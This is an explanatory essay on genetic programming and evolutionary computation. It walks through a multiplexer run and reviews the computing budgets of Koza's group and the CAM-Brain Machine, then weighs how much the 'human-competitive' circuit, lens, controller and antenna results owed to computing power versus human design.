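# Genetic programming and evolutionary computation: large computing budgets, narrow results, and what they say about compute as AI's missing ingredient

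## What is genetic programming, and where does its computing go?

Genetic programming (GP) is a method for producing computer programs automatically. A GP system starts with random programs, scores each one on a task, and breeds new programs from the better scorers. It repeats this cycle until a program solves the task or time runs out. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed the best-known form of the method starting in the late 1980s, as a general way to turn computing power into programs.

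Koza's group had some of the largest computing budgets in the AI research of its time. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counted 76 results from many research groups that matched human work by at least one of eight published criteria. Koza also predicted that faster machines would produce a growing number of more impressive results. Yet genetic programming remained a specialist's tool for fairly narrow design and modelling problems. This makes it a useful test of the compute thesis, the claim that computing power was what AI lacked before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

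### Origins

GP belongs to evolutionary computation, the family of methods that improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. In *Intelligent machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing named "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to machine intelligence, alongside logical search and the use of accumulated human knowledge. Koza points out that Turing's version had no population and no mating. Several schools later added these, with little regular contact between them until 1990. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, which improve engineering designs through random changes to their numerical settings. In the United States, John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out the genetic algorithm, in which strings in a population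 exchange segments. The strings have a fixed length, and each encodes a possible solution.

Evolving programs instead of strings took another decade or so. Stephen Smith evolved sets of if-then rules of varying length in 1980, Richard Forsyth evolved logical expressions in 1981, and Nichael Cramer evolved small programs in the mid-1980s. Koza (1989), in *Hierarchical Genetic Algorithms Operating on Populations of Computer Programs*, then applied a single algorithm to problems as varied as solving quadratic equations, discovering trigonometric identities, stacking blocks and recognising a simple shape. In his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, Koza concluded that virtually all problems in AI can be recast as a search for a computer program, and that GP can conduct the search. The first claim is hard to dispute, since computers do everything by running programs, but it was an open question whether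 GP could find those programs.

### One run, step by step

The 11-input multiplexer is a small problem that shows how genetic programming works. A multiplexer is a switch that outputs the value of one selected data bit. This version has three address bits, a0, a1 and a2, and eight data bits, d0 to d7. The address bits, read as the binary number a0 + 2·a1 + 4·a2, select the data bit. If a1 is 1 and the other two address bits are 0, the address is 2 and the output must equal d2. Eleven bits have $2^{11}$ = 2,048 combinations, few enough to test a candidate program on all of them. Koza (1991), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Learning the Boolean Multiplexer Function*, used the problem to introduce the method, and other researchers have since used it as a benchmark.

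Before a run the user makes five decisions, which Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list as the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, the control parameters and the rule for stopping. Terminals and functions together fix the representation: the building blocks and format in which the system writes candidates. Each candidate is a tree. Terminals, such as inputs and constants, sit at the leaves, and functions sit at the branching points and combine whatever comes up from below. For the multiplexer the terminals are the 11 input bits and the functions are AND, OR, NOT and IF, where IF returns its second argument when the first is 1 and its third argument when the first is 0. A small tree looks like this:

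```
        IF
      / |  \
    a2  d4  IF
          / |  \
        a0  d1  d0
```

Written on one line, it is `(IF a2 d4 (IF a0 d1 d0))`. When a2 is 1 the program outputs d4, and otherwise it outputs d1 or d0, depending on a0. A complete solution is not much bigger:

```
(IF a2 (IF a1 (IF a0 d7 d6) (IF a0 d5 d4))
       (IF a1 (IF a0 d3 d2) (IF a0 d1 d0)))
```

This solution has 22 nodes, counting every function and terminal. The IF function helps keep it small, because a single IF is itself a tiny multiplexer, with one address bit and two data bits. A direct translation into AND, OR and NOT takes 50 nodes. So the user's choice of ingredients, which Koza and Poli describe as usually straightforward, determines how hard the answer is to find as well as whether the search can find it at all. In other fields the ingredients carry more expert knowledge. Circuits use transistors, capacitors and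 resistors, and industrial controllers use integrators and gains.

The third decision is the fitness function, the automatic test that scores a candidate. Each scoring of a candidate is called a fitness evaluation. The user specifies what the program should do through this test, which can measure almost anything, such as prediction error, fuel used or points won in a game. For the multiplexer, fitness is the number of the 2,048 input cases on which the program gives the right output. A program whose output is unrelated to the right answer still scores about 1,024, because about half of its outputs are right by chance. A tree that only routes data bits earns a further 128 points for each of the eight addresses at which it picks the correct bit. The small tree above is correct at addresses 0, 1 and 4, so it scores 1,408. This partial credit is essential because, if the test returned only pass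 or fail, every early program would get the same score and selection could not favor the better ones.

The remaining decisions are administrative. The user sets the population size, the maximum program size, how often each breeding operation is used, and when the run should stop. The system then runs without help.

It first creates generation 0, growing each tree from the root by random draws from the functions and terminals up to a depth limit. Almost all of these programs are very poor, but some are a little less poor than others. The system scores them all and then picks parents by a lottery that favours high scores. The best program has no guaranteed place in the lottery's results, and a bad one sometimes gets lucky. Some of the chosen programs pass unchanged into the next generation. Most systems send the bulk of them to crossover, which makes a new program by swapping randomly chosen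 parts of two parents. Suppose the lottery picks the small tree and another tree with the same score, and the random cuts fall on the parts in bold:

| | Program | Cases correct, of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | (IF a2 **d4** (IF a0 d1 d0)) | 1,408 |
| Parent 2 | (IF a1 d2 **(IF a0 d5 d4)**) | 1,408 |
| Child 1 | (IF a2 **(IF a0 d5 d4)** (IF a0 d1 d0)) | 1,536 |
| Child 2 | (IF a1 d2 **d4**) | 1,280 |

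Child 1 combines two useful fragments and is now right at four addresses. The hope behind crossover is that good programs contain good parts and that swapping will sometimes bring them together. But crossover cuts programs without regard to which parts are useful. If it had swapped a2 in Parent 1 for d2 in Parent 2, the children would have scored 1,216 and 1,280, both worse than their parents. Every swap still produces a program that runs, because each function here takes in bits and returns a bit. Arithmetic problems need a small fix to guarantee this, such as a division function that returns 1 when the divisor is 0.

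Mutation makes a new program by randomly changing one parent, typically by replacing a subtree with a randomly generated one. Practitioners sometimes implement it by crossing the parent with a new random program, which they call "headless chicken" crossover. Koza used no mutation on the multiplexer problem.

The children replace the old population, and the cycle of scoring, selection and breeding starts again. The run ends when a program gets all 2,048 cases right or when it reaches its limit on generations. The result is the best program found at any point in the run. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, tabulate 54 of Koza's multiplexer runs, each with a population of 4,000. After 40,000 fitness evaluations, or ten generations, 28% of the runs had produced a correct program, and after 80,000, 90% had.

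### Two simpler kinds of search

Such numbers mean little without something to compare them with, and the usual comparisons are random search and hill climbing.

Random search samples candidates independently and keeps the best. Generation 0 of a GP run does this, and Koza and Poli treat it as the baseline for judging later generations. Random search has almost no chance of solving the multiplexer. If a generator always drew trees with the shape of the 22-node solution above, only the 15 leaves would be left to chance. There are $11^{15}$ ways to fill them, about 4 × $10^{15}$, and 12 are correct (they differ only in the order in which they check the address bits). That is one success in about 350 trillion draws. This figure is only a rough guide, because larger trees contain other solutions. But GP needs only tens of thousands of evaluations on the same problem, so selection clearly helps.

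Hill climbing keeps one candidate program, changes it at random, and undoes the change if the score falls. The version that Juels and Wattenberg applied to the multiplexer starts with a program consisting of a single random input bit. At each step it replaces a random node with another terminal or function, adding random inputs or dropping branches so that the new node has the right number of arguments. Accepting changes that leave the score the same lets the search move among equally good programs until it finds a better one.

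A hill climber can turn Parent 1 into Child 1 in a single step, but it has no second parent to supply the new fragment, so it must replace d4 with an IF and happen to draw a0, d5 and d4 as the arguments. On some problems a hill climber can also get stuck on a candidate that every small change makes worse, although Juels and Wattenberg report that their version has no such dead ends on the multiplexer or any other Boolean formula. In theory, a population should help with both problems by keeping many different partial solutions and letting crossover combine them. On the multiplexer, however, Juels and Wattenberg's hill climber needed fewer evaluations than Koza's GP.

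### Where the computing goes

Choosing parents and swapping subtrees takes very little work. Scoring a program means executing it, usually many times over, and this takes nearly all the time in most runs. The bill for one run is roughly

$$\text{node executions} = \text{population} \times \text{generations} \times \text{test cases} \times \text{nodes per program}$$

The first two factors multiply to give the number of fitness evaluations, which is why researchers normally compare search methods by that count instead of by running time.

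Koza reported an average of 46,667 fitness evaluations, over 21 runs, to reach a correct program for the multiplexer, a function that a student could write down in a few minutes. Each evaluation runs the candidate on all 2,048 cases, which makes about 96 million program executions. If the average program has 50 nodes, a modest guess, the total is nearly 5 billion node executions.

The multiplexer search made a respectable demonstration around 1990, but its 5 billion node executions are a small number by current standards. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) describes a single 16-core computer that performs the equivalent of up to 1.1 trillion node executions a second. At that speed the search would take about four thousandths of a second. A short run would probably not reach the full rate, because part of it comes from avoiding repeated calculation once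 the programs in a population behave alike.

All four factors tend to grow with the difficulty of the problem. Harder tasks need larger programs, and larger programs can go wrong in more ways, so the search needs more candidates. The number of test cases can grow fastest. Each additional input bit doubles the number of cases in an exhaustive test, so the next multiplexer in the series, with 4 address bits and 16 data bits, has $2^{20}$ cases, or just over a million. A user can test on a sample instead, but the evolved programs may then work only on that sample.

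In the basic method, very little of this work carries over to other problems. The system discards nearly every program it scores, and only the current population retains information from earlier evaluations. Each new problem starts from random trees, so having solved a multiplexer problem doesn't help with the next one.

The work divides well among processors. Within a generation, one program's score normally has no bearing on another's, so a thousand processors can evaluate a thousand programs at once and exchange only the scores and the chosen parents. Test cases can be split the same way. In *Massively Parallel Genetic Programming*, Juillé and Pollack argue that the widening range of GP applications made parallel machines a necessity. They also describe how awkward it is to use computers whose processors must all carry out the same instruction at once, when every program in the population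 is different. They point to a system by Koza and David Andre as one of the rare parallel implementations of the time. It ran on transputers, microprocessors designed to be linked in networks, and each could work through its own programs independently.

On engineering problems, computing fitness takes much more work than a quick pass over a tree. To score an analog circuit, the system has to build the circuit that the tree describes and run a simulator that calculates its voltages and currents, perhaps over a range of frequencies. If each simulation took one second, the 46,667 evaluations that the multiplexer needed would take 13 hours on one processor, and GP's own operations would be a negligible part of that time. A thousand processors would cut the wait to under a minute if the work divided perfectly. Making the tree interpreter faster, as Langdon did, would save almost nothing, since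 the processors spend their time inside the simulator. GP may therefore test fewer candidates with a large computing budget on a problem like this than with a small budget on a problem with a quick test, so the number of processor cycles alone is not a measure of how much searching took place.

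## How much computing did the 1990s projects use, and what did it buy?

Koza's group recorded cycle counts for every machine it used from 1987 to 2002, which give a rough guide to how much searching took place. The counts are in petacycles, each $10^{15}$ ticks of a processor's clock, or 33 days of work for a single 350 MHz Pentium II, the chip in the group's last machine. The first four columns below come from the record Koza published in the 2010 paper. The last two are calculations that assume each machine ran day and night for as long as the group used it.

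| Machine | In use | Petacycles a day | Human-competitive results | Petacycles if never idle | Petacycles per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | 5.5 | none |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| 64 PowerPCs (the Parsytec) | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | 800 | 67 |
| 70 Alphas | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | 21,900 | 1,800 |

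The last machine was 13,900 times as fast as the first. In 2002 the group also ran the Pentium cluster on a single problem for 28.8 days, instead of the typical 3.4, and Koza counts the longer run as a further ninefold increase in computing. That brings the total increase to 130,660-fold, or about five orders of magnitude.

According to Koza, each tenfold increase in computing brought a better class of result. The LISP machine solved toy problems. Next came results that matched human work but didn't involve patents, then duplicates of twentieth-century patented inventions, then duplicates of inventions patented in 2000 and 2001. The 28.8-day run produced two new designs for industrial controllers, which earned a US patent in 2005. Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc., made a stronger claim on its home page, that the results had improved "in synchrony" with the computing. The abstract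 of *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* includes the same phrase and a count of 36 results. In the 2010 paper, Koza more cautiously calls the results "broadly correlated" with computing power and warns that a cycle does different amounts of work on different machines.

### The machines

On the parallel machines, the group divided each population into islands, with each processor scoring and breeding its own subpopulation. Once a generation, each processor sent about 2% of its programs in each of four directions to neighbouring processors, where they replaced programs that had just been sent out. Processors did not wait for one another. If the incoming programs were late, a processor filled the gaps with copies of the programs it had sent. Scoring a generation often took a quarter of an hour or more, so this communication added very little to the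 running time. Bennett, Koza and colleagues, in *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop*, put the efficiency close to 100%, which is very unusual for parallel computing. They also say that on many problems the islands needed less total work to find a solution than one large population did.

The largest machine was built almost entirely from ordinary office hardware. It consisted of 500 mini-tower PCs with two processors each and no disks, screens or keyboards, connected by standard Ethernet cables and running the free Linux operating system. Two 25-ton air conditioners cooled it. Koza (1999), in *1000-Pentium beowulf computer for genetic programming research*, announced that it belonged to a privately funded group whose aims included an "invention machine". According to Genetic Programming Inc., the cluster could hold a population of 10 million programs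 with up to 3,000 nodes each. If each fitness evaluation took a tenth of a second, a generation of that size took about 17 minutes.

The company's description gives no price. The closest guide is the parts list Bennett and colleagues published for a ten-processor Alpha machine, which came to $18,134 at March 1999 prices, including shelving. The Pentium cluster was about 64 times as fast on a standard test of floating-point speed, so at the same price per unit of speed it would have cost around $1.2 million, plus cooling. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, since Pentiums and Alphas didn't sell at the same price per unit of speed.

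The small machine's ten Alphas matched the whole 64-processor Parsytec of 1995, so by 1999 any laboratory with 18,000 dollars could buy the computing behind nearly all of the group's published successes.

### What one run consumed

Bennett and colleagues list the 23 runs, nearly all on the Parsytec, that produced 14 of those successes. An average run lasted three and a half days, used 1.5 petacycles and scored 33 million programs, each taking a little over half a second of processor time. It scored about 700 times as many programs as the 11-input multiplexer needed.

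Individual runs varied widely around the average. The run that used the least computing took 30 minutes and 0.009 petacycles to find a minimal sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order). The run that used the most designed a voltage reference circuit, which has to hold a steady voltage when conditions change. That run took almost 26 days and 11.4 petacycles, more than 1,200 times as much computing. Other groups also got some good results with little computing. Bennett and colleagues estimate that Hugues Juillé used about 0.08 × $10^{15}$ operations to find a 13-item sorting network smaller than the best one in Donald Knuth's standard reference work.

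Runs on the Pentium cluster were far bigger. Comisky, Yu and Koza (2000) spent 22 hours, or 28 petacycles, on the design of a wire antenna. Each of the circuits that duplicated a patent from 2000 or 2001 took about 80 hours and 100 petacycles. The longest run works out as

$$28.8 \text{ days} \times 30 \text{ petacycles a day} = 864 \text{ petacycles} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ cycles}$$

A 16-core, 4 GHz desktop computer would need five months to run as many cycles, although each of its cycles does considerably more work.

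The run tested about 25 billion candidate controllers if each took a tenth of a second to score, or 250 million if each took ten seconds. Koza says simulators took up the majority of the computer time for most of the results.

### Was it the computing?

The final factor of ten is the weakest part of Koza's progression. The arithmetic is slightly off, since 28.8 days is 8.5 times 3.4 days, but Koza gives 9.3 in the text and uses 9.4 in the total. More importantly, long runs weren't new, as the Parsytec had already spent nearly 26 days on the voltage reference circuit. Comparing the longest run on each machine gives a 76-fold increase in computing, almost all of it from the difference in speed between the machines. The Alpha cluster doesn't fit the progression very well either, because it was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but none of the five classes of result belongs to it.

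The classes are an imperfect scale of difficulty. Two of them differ only in the date of the patent, and an invention from 2001 is not necessarily harder to duplicate than one from 1974. The dates also reflect which patents the group chose to target. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) reported that the group's earlier successes had all matched patents filed between 1917 and 1974, and that Koza then chose patents from 2000 or later because they showed what people could do with modern engineering software. At the time, two were finished and four were still being programmed. Koza said the project would stop at six, which is the number in the 2010 paper.

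A better argument for Koza's reading comes from the kinds of circuits evolved. Most of those evolved on the Parsytec were filters and amplifiers, judged by how they respond to different frequencies. Later circuits had to behave correctly from moment to moment, which usually takes a simulator much longer to check. Such problems would have been very slow on the older machines. A 100-petacycle run would have occupied the Parsytec for more than seven months. I expect at least some of the later results were out of reach in 1995 for this reason alone.

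But the software was changing at the same time as the hardware. Bennett and colleagues list two runs for the same sorting network on the same Parsytec, using successive versions of the group's general-purpose problem solver. The older version took 145 minutes and the newer one 30. One run of each is weak evidence, since luck matters a great deal in these searches, but a nearly fivefold speedup is comparable to the gain from replacing the Parsytec with the Alphas. On the Pentium cluster the group also began to evolve general solutions, in which formulas replace fixed component values. That is a change of representation, and in his table Koza credits it to the faster machine. Separating the two causes would have required running the new software on the old machine or the old software on the new one, and Koza's tables contain no such comparison.

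They also contain no failures. The Parsytec's usage gives some idea of what is missing. Its 23 successful runs used 36 petacycles in total, out of about 640 that the machine could have delivered over the four years up to 1999. So the successes account for 5 or 6% of its capacity, and the rest went on failed runs, repeats, unrelated work and idle time, in unknown proportions. The record would look the same if the group had tried ten problems for each one it solved.

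### Computing per result

The Parsytec and the Pentium cluster are the natural pair to compare, because Koza credits each with 12 results and one was 68 times as fast as the other. Suppose that both ran continuously:

$$\frac{0.44 \times 365 \times 5}{12} \approx 67 \qquad \frac{30 \times 365 \times 2}{12} \approx 1{,}800$$

Computing per result, in petacycles, rose about 27-fold. Put the other way round, the group went from 2.4 results a year to 6 with a machine 68 times as fast. (The cluster actually started work in July 1999, so the true figure for it may be somewhat higher.)

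This looks slightly worse than it is. The later results were harder, as even a sceptic should accept for the two new controllers, so they should be expected to need more computing. The group also chose to stop at six recent patents. And if the cluster was often idle, the computing used per result was less than 1,800.

A second comparison doesn't depend on the assumption about idle time. The average successful run on the Parsytec used 1.5 petacycles, and each of the recent-patent runs on the cluster used about 100, or 65 times as many. Runs on both machines lasted about three and a half days. The group probably picked problems and population sizes to fill the time it was willing to wait. If so, harder problems would have been run on faster machines even if they needed fewer cycles than they got, and we can't tell from the record how small a budget would have been enough.

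The counts also vary by source. For the Parsytec alone, Bennett and colleagues count 13 results, Genetic Programming Inc.'s home page lists 15, and Koza's 2010 table lists 12. The home page also lists five for the Alphas, where the 2010 table has two, and one for a 1994 machine. Its total for the machines before the Pentium cluster is therefore 21, compared with 16 in the 2010 table. The counts differ partly because it isn't clear what should count as one result. Bennett and colleagues count six circuits that compute squares, cubes, roots and similar functions as a single result, but two kinds of filter as two. Using the home page's 15 for the Parsytec changes the 27-fold rise to 34-fold, so at least the direction doesn't depend on which count one uses.

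Koza was fairly modest about the practical value. In Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing*, published after the controller patent, he said that the group now had a million times more computing power than in the late 1980s, and hoped that within ten years it could "play in the domain of real engineers".

### The CAM-Brain Machine

Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the Japanese telecommunications laboratory ATR, instead set out to build a computer specialized for large amounts of evolutionary search. The project began in 1993 and aimed to produce an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis still expected to finish on time. By December 1998, when the main technical account was written, the planned maximum had fallen to 40 million neurons.

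*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes a machine made of 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can rewire. Together they hold a cube of 13,824 simple cells, each of which can act as a neuron or as part of the wiring between neurons. A genetic algorithm evolves the instructions for growing the wiring. For one module of up to about 1,000 neurons, it tests up to 60,000 candidates, growing each one, feeding it signals and comparing its output with a target. The team's previous computer needed up to 69 minutes per module, or about 500 days for a brain of 10,000 modules. De Garis and colleagues promised about one second per module. By their own figures, the largest runs would take about five or six seconds (829 billion cell updates at up to 152 billion a second), which is still some 700 times faster than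 before. On this one task, they rated the machine as equal to as many as 10,000 Pentium IIs, or ten of Koza's clusters.

The modules they had evolved in software by then were small. One computed the exclusive-or of two signals and scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations with a population of 15, which is only about 300 evaluations. Another responded more strongly to a moving line than to random dots. People had to specify what each module should do and then design the connections between up to 32,768 modules. De Garis and colleagues wrote that once the machine arrived, the bottleneck would be human creativity.

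De Garis moved to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that bought one of the machines for half a million dollars and received it in the summer of 2000. In a bitter account that Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, he wrote that the machine overloaded the building's power supply, that Starlab didn't pay the whole bill, and that the supplier switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month, and reported that it did evolve modules in a few seconds. Four machines existed, and he guessed that most were unused. The profile *Hugo de Garis* adds that the manufacturer had stopped making the key chip, so only a few more machines could be built without a redesign.

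Guinness listed the machine in 2001 as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons, according to *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*. That is about 7% of the original target, and it counts all the neurons the hardware could hold, whether or not they did anything useful. The project ended because of unpaid bills, so it is weak evidence about what more computing would have achieved. Its planned showpiece, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors, does show one limit of the hardware, though. Testing thousands of candidate movements on a real robot would have been far too slow, so the team planned to evolve them in a commercial software simulator, and those modules would not have used most of the machine's speed.

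## How good were the "human-competitive" results, and how much did people supply?

In Koza's record, a rediscovered filter from 1917 and a newly patented controller each count as one result. Both are human-competitive, meaning that they meet at least one of eight criteria. The Humies, an annual contest for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary computation, used the same criteria from its start in 2004 until 2025. The organisers then replaced them with four tougher ones, listed in the contest's *Call For Entries*. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) counts how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met each of the old criteria.

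| | The result… | Winners, of 42 | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | matches or improves on a past patent, or would earn a patent today | 10 | must deserve a patent today |
| B | equals or beats a result that a journal once published as new | 20 | no longer counts |
| C | equals or beats an entry in an archive that experts maintain | 8 | no longer counts |
| D | deserves publication as a new scientific result | 29 | must have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal |
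| E | equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 | must beat it |
| F | equals or beats a past achievement in its field | 25 | no longer counts |
| G | solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 | counts only together with E |
| H | wins, or holds its own in, a contest against people or their programs | 9 | must win |

B, F and the first half of A are the loosest, because they have no time limit. A design that matches a 1917 patent qualifies, even though an engineer can now find the same design in a textbook. G requires no comparison with human work, only agreement that the problem is hard. A robot-soccer program by David Andre and Astro Teller qualifies under H, although it finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in 1998. E and the second half of A are the strict ones, because they compare the result with the best that people can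 do now. The 2026 revision keeps roughly these strict parts. Many results on Koza's list would probably fail it, since 31 of them involve patents and Koza counts only two of those as patentable new inventions.

### The 2010 list

The list covers work from 1994 to 2009. It contains 77 results, not 76, because two of them share the number 22. Sorted by field (a few could go in more than one row), they look like this:

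| Field | Results | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Analog circuits | 24 | filters, amplifiers, an electronic thermometer |
| Quantum computing | 9 | algorithms for small search problems |
| Mathematics and scientific modelling | 7 | algebraic terms, physical laws from data |
| Games | 7 | robot soccer, backgammon, chess endgames |
| Lens systems | 6 | telescope eyepieces |
| Software and algorithms | 6 | a sorting network, bug fixes |
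| Controllers | 4 | industrial feedback controllers |
| Image analysis | 4 | texture features, interest points |
| Other hardware | 4 | an antenna, photonic crystals, mechanisms |
| Proteins | 3 | finding segments that cross a cell membrane |
| Other | 3 | job scheduling, organisation design, call quality |

Half of these are physical devices or controllers, and Koza co-authored 40 of the 77. The total also depends on how finely one divides the work, since the six lens systems came from one project. Two of the image-analysis entries are doubtful even by the field's own standards. The judges of the first Humies gave each a $200 merit prize but marked both "Not Human-Competitive", according to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, a record of entries and winners since the contest began.

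### A filter, from one capacitor to a patented design

A low-pass filter lets slow electrical oscillations through and blocks fast ones, for instance to keep high notes out of a bass loudspeaker. Koza's group evolved one in 1996, and it's probably the clearest example of how the circuit results came about.

In the multiplexer problem, each tree was a program that solved the problem directly. For circuits, the group used trees as building instructions, a method Koza calls developmental genetic programming. Every tree starts from the same simple circuit, often a single modifiable wire. Some functions replace a wire with a component, such as a capacitor or an inductor, and set its value. Others split a wire into two branches, in series or in parallel, or connect it to a distant point in the circuit. The system then writes the finished circuit as a netlist, a table with one row for each component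 and its connections. The simulator uses the netlist to calculate the circuit's output at many frequencies, and the fitness function compares that output with the target. The target in this case was about as demanding as a fifth-order elliptic filter, a standard and fairly sharp design.

The best circuit in generation 0 had one working part, a capacitor between the signal and the ground. Capacitors conduct fast oscillations better than slow ones, so this one drained off some of the unwanted signal. With a suitable value, it leaves a fraction

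$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_c)^2}}$$

of a signal with frequency $f$, where $f_c$ is the cut-off frequency that the capacitor's value sets. Suppose the filter has to pass everything up to 1,000 Hz and reduce everything above 2,000 Hz to a thousandth. A capacitor with a cut-off at 1,000 Hz leaves 45% of the signal at 2,000 Hz and has already lost 29% at 1,000 Hz. It fails badly, but it scores better than a bare wire, so selection has something to favour.

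The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground, like the one in generation 0, and an inductor in the path of the signal. Above the cut-off, $n$ such parts with well-chosen values leave roughly $(f_c/f)^n$ of the signal. Ten parts are therefore about enough for the thousandfold reduction in the example, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The evolved ladder had fourteen, and it infringes the patent that George Campbell received for this design in 1917.

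Koza explains why runs like this start small. Two capacitors and two inductors work as a filter only if all four are in the right places and have compatible values, which almost never happens in a random tree. The search therefore has to begin with a single useful part and add others while the score improves. This works for filters because each extra part can help a little, but it wouldn't work for a device that does nothing useful until the last part is in place.

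People supplied the following:

- the problem itself, which they knew had a solution
- the frequencies to pass and block, and how strictly
- the starting circuit
- the types of component
- the ways of connecting them
- the simulator, which contains the physics of circuits
- the formula that turns the simulator's output into one score
- the population size, the limit on program size and the stopping rule

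The search supplied the number of components, the connections between them and all their values. That is much of an engineer's work in designing a filter, and the instructions did not explicitly favour a ladder. But the comparison is with Campbell's work from 1917. An engineer in 1996 could have looked up a ladder filter in a handbook and calculated the values in minutes.

### Twelve patents and a new one

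Koza's group also took on six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. The circuits, from patents issued in 2000 and 2001, were a cubic function generator, a variable capacitor, a voltage-to-current converter, a low-voltage balun (which links balanced and unbalanced lines), a high-current load and a tunable filter. The lens systems were all eyepieces, from patents issued between 1940 and 2000.

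One function handled nearly all of the lens construction. It adds the next surface, with a given curvature, at a given distance from the last one, and specifies the glass or other material. Optical designers already write lens systems in this form. In the run on Albert Konig's 1940 eyepiece, the best candidate in generation 0 was one lens that focused light very roughly where it should. The final design had four lenses, met the specification and infringed Konig's patent.

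That was the only infringement among the six lens systems, and the tunable filter was the only one among the six circuits. The other ten designs also met the specifications, but some used the inventor's principle in a form that the patent didn't cover, and others didn't resemble the inventor's solution at all. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions, and nothing in the search favors the one that a person thought of first.

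This is good evidence that the system didn't just have the answers built in, but weaker evidence that the designs were as good as the originals. Koza concedes that the fitness measure generally leaves out some of what the inventor had in mind, consciously or not. An inventor may have cared about cost, ease of manufacture or tolerance of imperfect parts. An evolved design is scored only on the requirements that people put in the test, so it could meet them all and still be worse in practice.

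The controllers are a stronger case, since the evolved designs beat methods in current use. A controller keeps something, such as the temperature of a furnace, close to a desired value. The usual kind is the PID controller, which calculates its output $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between the desired and the actual value:

$$u = K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer has to choose $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$ for each furnace or motor, and tuning rules give formulas for doing so. In the best-known rules, which John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942, the engineer increases the gain until the system oscillates steadily, then notes that gain, $K_u$, and the period of the oscillation, $T_u$. The rules then set $K = 0.6K_u$, $T_i = 0.5T_u$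 and $T_d = 0.125T_u$.

Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter evolved controllers from standard parts such as integrators, differentiators, amplifiers and adders. This produced new tuning rules for PID controllers and three non-PID controllers. The new rules outperformed both the Ziegler–Nichols rules and the more recent ones by Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund, and the three new controllers outperformed PID controllers that used either set. The group applied for a patent in July 2002 and received US patent 6,847,851 in January 2005. This is the best-certified result of Koza's group, because a patent examiner is an outside judge of novelty. But a patent doesn't establish that anyone wants the invention, and Koza reports no factory that uses the controllers.

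### An antenna and a chip

Two other well-known cases were tested in the physical world. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that flew three small satellites from March to June 2006. The antenna was the first evolved hardware in space. The main function adds a straight piece of wire with a given length and angle, and a simulator scores the antenna. The work shared the gold award at the first Humies.

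The mission's contractor designed an antenna by hand for the same requirements, and the evolved antennas performed about as well. Lohn and colleagues used two algorithms, one with GP-style trees that let the antenna's arms branch, and one closer to an ordinary genetic algorithm that didn't allow branching. The best antennas from each were about equally good, so the tree representation doesn't seem to have mattered much here.

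In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to set 1,800 configuration bits on a corner of a rewirable chip containing 100 logic cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with no clock to measure time. A computer tested each candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulator, playing it the tones and measuring the output, which took about five seconds. A population of 50 over 5,000 generations comes to 250,000 tests, or two weeks. A faster computer would have saved little time, because the tones would have taken just as long to play.

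The circuit worked, but it relied on properties of that particular piece of silicon. Some cells with no apparent connection to the output were necessary, and when Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, it performed worse until it had evolved further. This is what one should expect, because Thompson tested every candidate on the same patch of silicon at about the same temperature, so the test did not reward circuits that would work elsewhere. A simulator would have prevented the problem only if it left out the physics that the circuit exploited.

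### What the cases have in common

All of these problems came with an automatic score that was accurate enough to search against and cheap enough to compute thousands or millions of times. The cleanest example is in mathematics. Spector, Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic Programming for Finite Algebras*, studied algebras with three or four elements and a single operation, which a small table defines completely. One goal was a Mal'cev term, an expression $m(x, y, z)$ that uses only this operation and satisfies

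$$m(x, x, y) = m(y, x, x) = y$$

for all values of $x$ and $y$. With four elements that makes just 28 cases to check, and a candidate that passes them all is certainly correct. GP found a term with 39 operations, where the fastest earlier method often gave terms with millions. It also needed far less time than exhaustive search would have. The award-winning work led to new mathematical theory, and Spector and colleagues could fairly claim to have produced the first practical solution to an open problem. It would be hard to design a problem better suited to GP.

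Experts had also designed the representations, in most cases long before GP. Netlists, lens prescriptions and the standard parts of controllers are compact languages in which a short description usually specifies a sensible design.

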